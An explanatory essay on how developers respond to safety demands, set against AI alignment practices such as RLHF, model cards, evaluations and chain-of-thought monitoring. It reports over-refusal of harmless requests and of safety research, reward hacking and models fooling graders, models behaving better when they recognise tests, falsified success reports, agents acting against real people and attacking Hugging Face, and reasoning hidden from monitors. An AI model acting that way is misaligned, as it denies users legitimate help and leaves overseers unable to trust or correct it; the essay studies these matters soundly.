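A large company could run such an experiment when it introduces a static analysis tool, by randomly dividing its teams into three groups. The first would get a plain notice that the tool is available. The second would get the same notice from a friendly advocate who admits the tool's drawbacks. The third would get it from a zealous advocate who allows no exceptions and says that professionals don't ship unchecked code. All three groups would get the same tool, instructions and amount of help.

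The plain-notice group, which heard from no advocate, is essential for detecting backlash. Backlash would mean that the zealous group used the tool less than this group did. A comparison with the friendly group isn't enough, because lower use in the zealous group might only mean that zeal persuaded fewer people.

After three months and again after a year, the researchers would ask people anonymously what they thought of the advocate and the tool. They would also count how many teams had installed the tool and how many warnings each team had fixed. They could tell half the teams in each group that the tool was compulsory, to see whether this makes the advocate's zeal more annoying or makes the advocate's tone irrelevant.

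The number of people needed is large but not absurd. Say that 40% of developers use the tool regularly after a friendly message, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%. The usual formula for the number in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.7]}{(0.4-0.3)^2} \approx 353$$

Teammates influence each other, though, so eight people on one team provide less information than eight strangers. If the correlation within teams is 0.1, each group needs $1 + 7 \times 0.1 = 1.7$ times as many developers, or about 600 developers in 75 teams. The three groups together would need about 1,800. Testing whether compulsion changes the effect of tone would take roughly four times as many.

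The company would also have to be willing to deliberately irritate a third of its developers. It could limit the zealous message to the kind of thing advocates already write, without personal abuse, and explain the experiment afterwards. Researchers could run a cheaper version with an AI code reviewer, varying its tone between developers while it reported the same faults. But developers may find it easier to ignore a lecture from a machine than one from a colleague, so a null result wouldn't rule out an effect when the lecture comes from a person.

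## How AI developers have responded to safety and ethics demands

AI developers have faced most of the demands that programmers faced, from voluntary practices to laws, but in a much shorter time. The alignment practice they adopted fastest needed hardly any promotion because it made their models easier to sell.

### Training from human feedback

A language model that has only learned to predict text is awkward to use. If someone asks it a question, it may reply with a list of similar questions, because such lists are common on the internet. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described a method that largely fixed this:

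1. Contractors write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to each of many further requests, and contractors rank them.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers that people ranked higher.
4. The first model practises on more requests, and reinforcement learning adjusts it so that its answers earn higher scores.

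If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, its prediction of how often people will prefer A is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1, for example, it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time.

Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the ordinary 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Even for the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. The models got worse at some standard tests, which the researchers called an "alignment tax", but mixing some ordinary text prediction into the training removed much of this loss.

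Paul Christiano helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback because he was worried about safety, but a company could want a model that followed instructions without sharing his worries. OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and its competitors could see the benefit for themselves. The benefit of what Everett Rogers called a preventive innovation is harder to see, because it is the absence of an unwanted event.

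Developers now get much of their training feedback from software. Judge models grade answers against written principles, and in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the result directly. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), for instance, scores answers to harmless requests by averaging two models' grades, one for helpfulness and one for not refusing. Some practices that customers never see have also spread. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models.

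### Over-refusal and its critics

Developers also used this kind of training to make models refuse dangerous requests, and here the tax was harder to avoid. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", an everyday question about stopping a program. After such training, a model may refuse it because of the word "kill".

Researchers measure over-refusal by sending a model harmless requests that look harmful and counting the refusals. Another model usually does the counting, as GPT-5.1 did for *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers also have to test the model being studied on harmful requests, since a model that answered everything would score perfectly on the harmless ones.

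Models can still refuse harmless requests at very high rates. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that accept spoken requests, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.80% of the harmless ones and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.40%. Everyday users would see far fewer refusals, because the researchers chose every request to provoke mistakes. If one harmless request in 200 looked harmful, a model that refused 48.8% of those and no others would refuse about one harmless request in 400. In April 2025, Meta reported figures closer to ordinary use: Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on contested political and social subjects, down from 7% for Llama 3.3.

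Some developers were annoyed enough to undo models' refusal training. In 2023 Eric Hartford, who published "uncensored" versions of open models, explained how he deleted the refusals from a set of training examples and trained a model on the rest. He argued that a program running on his own computer should do what he asked. He also wanted people to be able to add their own safeguards afterwards, so he objected more to someone else controlling the model than to alignment itself. The next year an art studio released Goody-2, a parody chatbot that found an ethical reason to refuse every request.

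The joke was partly about tone. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* grades refusals from 1 to 5, and its description of the worst grade includes "moralizes/scolds". According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), GPT-4o gave 144 refusals without explanation in one set of tests, and 72% of them were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons. But a polite refusal is no more useful than a rude one to someone who wants to stop a Python process. A programmer can ignore an effective false positive from a static analysis tool and keep working, whereas a refusal stops the work, as did Google's compiler errors, for which Google allowed no false alarms.

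AI companies responded by changing how they train their models. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said that earlier models had often refused requests unnecessarily. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI shifted the focus of its safety training from whether a request was acceptable to whether the answer was safe. If someone asks how much energy it takes to light a certain firework, the model can explain the safety rules and leave out figures that would help someone build a bomb.

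Researchers have also found ways to reduce refusals without retraining. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from a set of candidates. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that when a model wrongly refuses, words that would have begun a proper answer are still among the candidates. Making those words more likely to be chosen when a request seems harmless reduced wrong refusals by 10.35% on average, and the models refused malicious requests slightly more often. The gain is modest, but it shows that the trade-off between safety and usefulness isn't fixed.

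Little of this resentment was backlash in the strict sense, because the models were refusing requests they should have answered. Once the companies treated the complaints as faults to fix, the resentment became less of a reason to abandon safety training.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a section on the work's broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) examined these sections in all 1,898 accepted papers.

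The statements had a mean length of 169 words and a median of 138. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, which NeurIPS allowed for very theoretical work. Opting out in this way is the right response for people who object to a task that doesn't fit their work. Even among theory papers, though, only 25% did so, compared with 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

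Authors used words meaning "positive" an average of 4.6 times per statement and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times. The averages for "strength" and "limitation" were 1.3 and 0.6. Counting words is crude, since an author who denies that a system has negative effects still uses the word "negative". But authors unsurprisingly dwelt on the benefits of papers they were trying to publish. Some wrote thoughtful statements anyway, so the rule produced more than token compliance.

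Authors mostly complained that they did not know what to do. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara et al., 2021) describes the official guidance as limited and cites earlier research in which authors wanted examples and were confused about how the statements would be assessed. The 2021 organisers surveyed authors and concluded that authors wanted both more guidance and more flexibility. The organisers then replaced the separate section with a checklist that included a question about whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society.

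The checklist takes less effort to complete and lets authors discuss harms wherever they fit in the paper, but reviewers still can't tell how long anyone thought about the answers. The 2021 version asked only about harms, so it didn't invite authors to advertise benefits, but later versions ask about both. By 2025 NeurIPS was rejecting papers submitted without the checklist, although authors could answer "no" to a question if they explained why.

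### Blank sections in model cards

NeurIPS could reject papers, but nobody has similar control over the millions of models that people share online. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2018) proposed a voluntary remedy, the model card, which is a one- or two-page document that describes a model's purpose, its limitations and how well it works for different groups of people.

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, counted 74,970 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, in October 2022. Only 32,111 had a card, or about 43%, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then checked which sections each card contained:

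| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

In model cards, developers described how they had trained the model, which they already knew and other developers needed to know. Describing limitations takes more thought, and users told Hugging Face that the limitations section was one of the two hardest to write. Few cards had a section on environmental impact, and software had written about 85% of those sections. It recorded emissions during training and added the figure to the card, so the developers did no extra work.

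Liang and colleagues also tested whether good cards bring any benefit. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models with little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. Weekly downloads of these models rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models. The employee didn't need to be a model's creator to write a useful card, which suggests that most blanks were there because people hadn't bothered to fill them in.

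Newer counts vary widely with the method. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% mentioned at least one safety-related keyword, though a keyword is weak evidence that a card documents safety well. In a review of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. It found a description of limitations for 16.74% and an assessment of safety risks for 9.76%. The tool probably missed some, since it found no entries for certain other items in any of the models. Even so, popular models clearly have much better documentation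 than the rest.

Developers mostly ignored the hard parts of model cards, as Google's engineers ignored the FindBugs dashboard. Nothing in this evidence suggests that developers resent the cards.

### Ethics staff inside companies

Some companies hired people to raise ethics concerns in person. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. These workers generally found the product teams "agreeable". One, called Kate in the paper, said everyone was happy to help.

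Ethics workers often did not get the help they needed. Managers set launch dates that left no time for checking models for bias, even on teams that would gladly have done it. Companies also judged people by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics workers could rarely prove that a safeguard would improve those numbers. When one interviewee recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether they needed to score 80% or 85%, and he had no answer. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics workers depended on, and an intern called James had three bosses in three months.

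These advocates were tactful. One, Kate, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics", which she considered loaded words, and told teams she was there to help them "make a better product". Another, Ayesha, worried about contacting engineers too often. Their tact probably avoided some quarrels, but it didn't give them the authority to delay a launch. Several said they had more success when they joined a project early, before changes required redoing finished work.

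Some engineers became defensive, and others acknowledged a criticism but said they wouldn't act on it. One director bristled when the interviewer asked whether he had ever consulted the fairness team. He said ethical problems rarely came up at his company, although academics had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias.

Speaking bluntly was risky. A worker called Sam said that "being very loud about putting more brakes on it" could get someone into trouble. Dave, who had started the ethics work at his previous company, left partly because he expected to become a whistle-blower with no protection. More than 150 people were invited to take part in the study, but many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements, so it may have missed the worst conflicts. It also includes little testimony from the engineers. Agreeing with a colleague about ethics is easy, and some of those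 who seemed agreeable may just have been polite.

### The 2023 letters and the "doomer" label

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter in which it asked all AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a pause if the companies didn't agree. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

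Many of the angriest replies came from people who also wanted restraints on AI. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes outrage among AI ethics researchers, nearly all of whom complained that the letters neglected the harm AI was already doing. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, pointed out that some signatories ran the companies and could have paused whenever they liked. Joanna Bryson called the second letter "openly regulatory interference". The two letters asked for very different things, and even the milder one drew criticism. Gentler wording would not have addressed these critics' objections, which were to the signatories and to the harms the letters put first.

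Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for over twenty years, refused to sign the letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. In *Time* magazine he called for shutting down all large training runs indefinitely and said countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. His demands made the pause look moderate, so he might have produced a radical flank effect. He also gave opponents an easy way to make everyone worried about extinction sound extreme.

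Those opponents called people who expected a catastrophe "doomers", and the word spread into professional arguments. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, including how likely AI is to cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Katja Grace, who runs the survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate its methods.

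Opponents of safety and ethics demands could be zealous too. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among his enemies and wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths. A machine-learning engineer who wanted to stay out of the argument would have found both sides judging people's character by their views on AI.

### Two California bills

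Two California bills on the most powerful AI models allow a rough comparison. State senator Scott Wiener proposed them a year apart, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in September 2025.

| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish an edited copy | Publish one and follow it |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
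| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Responsibility for disasters | Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent them, and the state could sue | No new liability for the harm itself |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state | Report to the state |
| Whistle-blowers | Protected | Protected |

Machine-learning researchers were prominent among the opponents of SB 1047. They included Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known researchers in the field. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor known for her work on image recognition, called the bill well-meaning but argued that it would harm universities and open models. Once developers have published a model, anyone can modify it and run it elsewhere, so the original developers cannot shut down every copy or prevent every misuse. Li had founded a company with backing from Andreessen's investment firm, which was campaigning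 against the bill, but her objection makes sense without that connection.

Some researchers supported the bill, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as did more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Wiener accused some investors of falsely telling developers that they might go to prison for failing to foresee a disaster.

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other experts to lead a group on AI policy. Their June 2025 report recommended requiring companies to disclose more about their safety work and protecting whistle-blowers, and Wiener based SB 53 on these recommendations. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Meta called it a step in the right direction. Some industry groups still objected, mainly because they wanted a single national law, but researchers did not revolt as they had in 2024.

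SB 53 differed from SB 1047 in both content and presentation. It dropped the duties that had worried developers of open models, and its supporters talked more about transparency than about preventing a catastrophe. A leading opponent of SB 1047 had also helped design the new approach. The content probably mattered more, because the main objections to SB 1047 concerned particular clauses that SB 53 left out. Anthropic's response to SB 1047 supports this. It asked for changes in 2024, and after Wiener accepted several of them in August, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, even though the tone of the debate had not improved. The concessions didn't satisfy OpenAI, which opposed the amended bill and argued that such rules should be national.

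In Europe, too, companies accepted some demands and rejected others. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies could follow to show they were complying with the EU's AI Act. It had chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, though Google warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act, but it still had to obey the Act itself. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called other parts harmful to innovation, which suggests that companies' objections weren't simply a dislike of safety rules. The signatures don't show how much work each company then did to follow the code.

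### Do researchers reject the concern or the remedy?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Because the first two figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone who holds both views could accept evaluations before release and still find the open letters absurd.

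Experts from industry agreed most strongly that people overstate the risks, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale. But they were the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time, averaging 1.86, compared with 2.14 for safety researchers. These averages come from fewer than twenty people in industry and about ten in safety research, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. Only about 10% of those invited took part, and people interested in safety were probably more likely to do so.

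Many were unfamiliar with the ideas behind the warnings. 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to resist being switched off. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing the term and disagreeing that the warnings are overstated was only 0.23, and the causation could run the other way, since people who think a danger is exaggerated have less reason to read about it.

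Field also ran a small experiment on the style of advocacy. Each participant read one of four texts, including a sober explanation by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions barely changed with any of the texts. Participants rated Russell's the most convincing, and one complained about a text's "usual dramatic narrativization of events". With 87 people divided among four texts, the experiment could have detected only a very large backlash.

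In mid-2024, for the largest survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11%, and 5% named hype.

This is consistent with the AI Impacts survey of 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for one version of that survey's extinction question. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. The two surveys suggest that an advocate who opens with extinction is raising a concern that few researchers put first, even if many take it seriously.

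Researchers are more divided over remedies. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, 20 of whom considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. They were split over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if a company crossed them, but almost all favoured transparency measures. The two California bills differ in roughly the same way. The sample leaned towards people who had already thought about the subject, since many had published on it or came through the interviewers' contacts.

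*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a similar split over what to do about AI systems that might have experiences. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI researchers' average support for developers adopting safeguards now was 0.79. They were neutral about immediate regulation (−0.09), whereas the public supported it (0.81). Researchers seem to prefer adopting safeguards themselves to being required to by law. They may support regulation less than the public does because they understand the technical difficulties better, or because the law would bind them and not the public.

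Support for slowing down may have grown among AI researchers. Tech Brew (2025) described a survey in which four in ten researchers said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% disagreed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by November 2026, more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Wanting to slow down is a stronger position than rejecting maximum speed, so support probably did grow if the two groups of researchers were even roughly similar.

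### The critics' case

O'Donovan and colleagues think their results support the view of Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. In this view, most of the harm will depend on how people use AI, and society can reduce it with the means it uses elsewhere, such as liability, security work and industry-specific rules.

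A serious objection to much safety advocacy is that it proposes remedies with definite drawbacks for a danger nobody can reliably estimate. There are no past cases from which to calculate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and no accepted theory to work from. The largest companies can most easily comply with licences, audits and limits on open models, so these measures would leave control of a very important technology to a few organisations that critics already distrust. The world would have given up competition and outside scrutiny for nothing if the danger is smaller than advocates think. If the danger is real, a mistake by any one developer would matter more because there would be so few of them.

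Advocates can reply that the risk could be higher than critics think as well as lower, and that an irreversible disaster is worth making sacrifices to avoid even if it is unlikely. That justifies some sacrifice, but it doesn't justify any particular remedy or answer the point about concentrated power. The critics' case is weaker where it assumes there is plenty of time. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about, but many of the people building such systems no longer think so.

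### Warnings from inside the companies in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reported more than 1,100 signatories, and ACS, the Australian Computer Society's publication, later counted over 1,250. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

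The new statement asked for much less than the 2023 letter, which had told companies to stop training. Its signatories wanted to make slowing down possible, but didn't say when anyone should do it. This time they were also practitioners, so they were hard to dismiss as outsiders who didn't understand the technology.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows that one of his posts had 24.1 million views within two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support of him, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). One might have expected Coxon's former colleagues to turn on him, because in experiments by Monin and colleagues, people who had gone along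 with something doubtful tended to dislike those who refused. Hubinger's support doesn't rule this out, since he works on safety himself and any colleagues who were angry with Coxon had good reasons to keep quiet in public.

Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Christiano said there was a meaningful risk of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Several company leaders called for a slowdown but were reluctant to slow down alone, and wanted governments or other outsiders to restrain everyone at once.

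The open resistance came mostly from outside the companies. President Trump opposed slowing AI development because he feared China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. They also describe a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Critics in China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

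On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they claimed that the companies' leaders had made an unlawful agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. The suit turns the critics' point about concentrated power into a legal claim. Competitors that agree to hold back a product may be protecting the public, their profits or both, and subscribers can object without believing that AI is harmless. Whatever the courts decide, the case gives company lawyers a reason to advise executives to say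 less about slowing down, even if their engineers support a slowdown.

Christiano went further in a November lecture in Toronto, saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). His reason was that the kind of training he helped invent rewards a model for getting a high score, which it can do either by helping people or by learning what fools the grader. Companies adopted the method because customers could see that it made models more useful, but a model that has learned to game its grading well will look just as useful to them.

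## Which lessons carry over to alignment practices

The history of static analysis, TDD and Rust is a guide to AI only if alignment practices resemble them in the ways that shaped programmers' reactions, and in several ways they clearly do. The benefit is mostly preventive, so a developer who trains deception out of a model before release never learns how many users the model would have misled. The developer also bears much of the cost, in staff time, computing and sometimes a product that is more expensive to run. Researchers dispute some of the evidence. For example, they disagree about how closely the reasoning that many models write out before answering matches what the models compute. And many of the people asking for these practices work outside the teams that would have to carry them out.

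Advocates and builders overlap more in AI, though. In September 2026 critics said that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to evaluate and report exactly this (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). The next day, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Someone like him is more likely to need a way to adopt safeguards without losing to competitors who don't than another warning that AI is dangerous.

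### Where the analogy weakens

A buffer overflow is a fault whatever the programmer intended, and software can detect it by comparing two numbers. Misalignment rarely has such a clear test. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, has one because it covers only whether an agent's report materially misled the user, regardless of the agent's intent. To label a report a falsification, the auditor must find an explicit claim in it that contradicts the record of the agent's actions. An auditor can check "all tests passed" this way, but not whether a model did worse research than it could have. Developers will therefore be able to reasonably dispute many findings, which is an argument against letting those findings block work the way Google's compiler errors do. Advocates would do better to start with the kinds of deception that auditors can check against a log.

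Feedback may also come late or never. A programmer who ignores a crash warning may hear from users within days, but a model that behaves well only during tests can pass them all. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes how test results can mislead in both directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it wouldn't do to real systems, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. It may also look safer than it is if it recognises an alignment test and behaves better than usual. Rogers would expect such poor observability to slow voluntary adoption, which strengthens the case for requirements. It also means that advocates can't promise sceptics they will soon see the benefit.

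A team that skips TDD mostly makes trouble for itself, whereas much of the harm from AI agents falls on people who never chose to use them. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and by October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Builders tend to give too little weight to harm to other people, which strengthens the case for outside pressure and law. But the harm here came from a safety test, so the practices that advocates promote need safeguards too.

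A few companies do most of the work on the most advanced models, so advocates can focus on a small number of managers, and one company can build a practice into tools that all its researchers use. But each refusal matters more, and the companies compete. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo use the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable. Everyone might gain if all developers accepted this loss, but each may refuse for fear that its rivals won't accept it. An agreement or law that binds all of them might solve that problem, but changing the tone of the request doesn't.

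Finally, AI agents now write much of the code, so a rule may constrain tools more than people. When an agent has to satisfy Rust's strict compiler, the extra work takes computing time rather than a programmer's effort. In *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, the language designer nikomatsakis (2026) quotes David Tolnay as saying that Meta's engineers had written twice as much Rust so far this year as in the previous nine years combined. TypeScript grew even faster, so much of the increase is probably because code has become easier to produce. Still, if fewer people have to do the tedious part, stricter rules should cause less resentment.

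Agents also make it possible to comply with a rule only on paper with almost no effort. In one case in *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a user asks DeepSeek-V4-Pro for a polished report saying that a failed software deployment succeeded. The model writes that the deployment succeeded, that the system is operating normally and that no further action is needed. Anyone who enforces a rule by collecting reports will need to compare them with the logs.

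### Four practices compared

To test for deception, developers put a model in situations where it could mislead people and examine what it does. If the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is kept readable, people or another model can monitor it for signs of trouble. Developers screen training data by removing material such as papers on dangerous viruses before training. Developers usually publish test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model.

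| Practice | Cost | Evidence of benefit | False alarms | Ease of checking | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for deception before release | Staff and computing time for each model | Fairly good for known misbehaviour, poor for hidden misbehaviour | Most alarms, if real faults are rare | Outsiders need access to the model | Developers, and governments that run their own tests |
| Keeping written reasoning readable | Lost efficiency, of unknown size | Good for reconstructing incidents, but at risk as models improve | Depend on the monitor | Hard, as outsiders often see only summaries | Developers, and customers if prices rise |
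| Screening training data | Under 1% of training computation in one study | Good against casual misuse, poor against determined retraining | Harmless documents removed | Hard without the data, though outsiders can test what the model knows | Developers, and scientists who need the missing knowledge |
| Publishing test results | Low, apart from bad publicity | Makes trends visible, but did not stop Astra's release | Public alarm over harmless results | Easy to see that a report exists, hard to verify it | Developers, especially candid ones |

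The best recent evidence on testing comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, counted the misbehaviour, and compared these forecasts with what happened after release. For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time. Older tests built from difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, close to chance. Including misaligned actions, such as deceiving users about tools, lowered the new method's figure to 84%.

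The forecasts of how often a behavior would occur were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of calculator hacking, a way of earning training rewards without doing what the developers wanted, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix.

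A model that misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it is a harder problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where they had chances to sabotage safety research. A grading model flagged some conversations, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. The researchers found no sabotage, but warned that they might have missed a model that waited until it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

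Two of the models also often refused to help with the safety research, so over-refusal can obstruct alignment work. This happened in AISI's real work too, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused one task until a researcher wrote a file explaining why it was important.

Being able to read AI models' reasoning has already helped investigators. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without human direction. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). OpenAI has said its monitoring system would probably have caught the activity if it had been running (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

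Developers give up some efficiency if they keep a model's reasoning in writing so that it can be monitored. Kahn describes a design called recurrent depth, which saves computing power but leaves some of a model's reasoning unwritten. The evidence on whether monitorability reduces capability is mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports only a weak and variable link between a model's capability and how easy it was to monitor, but one small, highly monitorable model lost a lot of performance.

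After reports that Astra used recurrent depth, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if they were true the company seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Pachocki and several colleagues complained that the publication behind the reports had caused undue alarm, and said they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki wrote that "we care deeply" about this kind of monitoring. The publicity annoyed the researchers, but nothing they said suggests that it turned them against monitoring.

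OpenAI then disclosed that Astra showed "a substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor its reasoning, and released it anyway. The problem extends beyond Astra's design. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better basic training lets models solve more without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write. The paper predicts that monitoring will become harder as models improve. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

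Outsiders can't easily check a model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that, as of May 2026, OpenAI gave its customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. Even someone with the full text needs to know what to measure. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores whether a person can follow the text and whether it contains all the reasoning needed for the answer. A model could score well on both and still write reasoning that differs from what it did.

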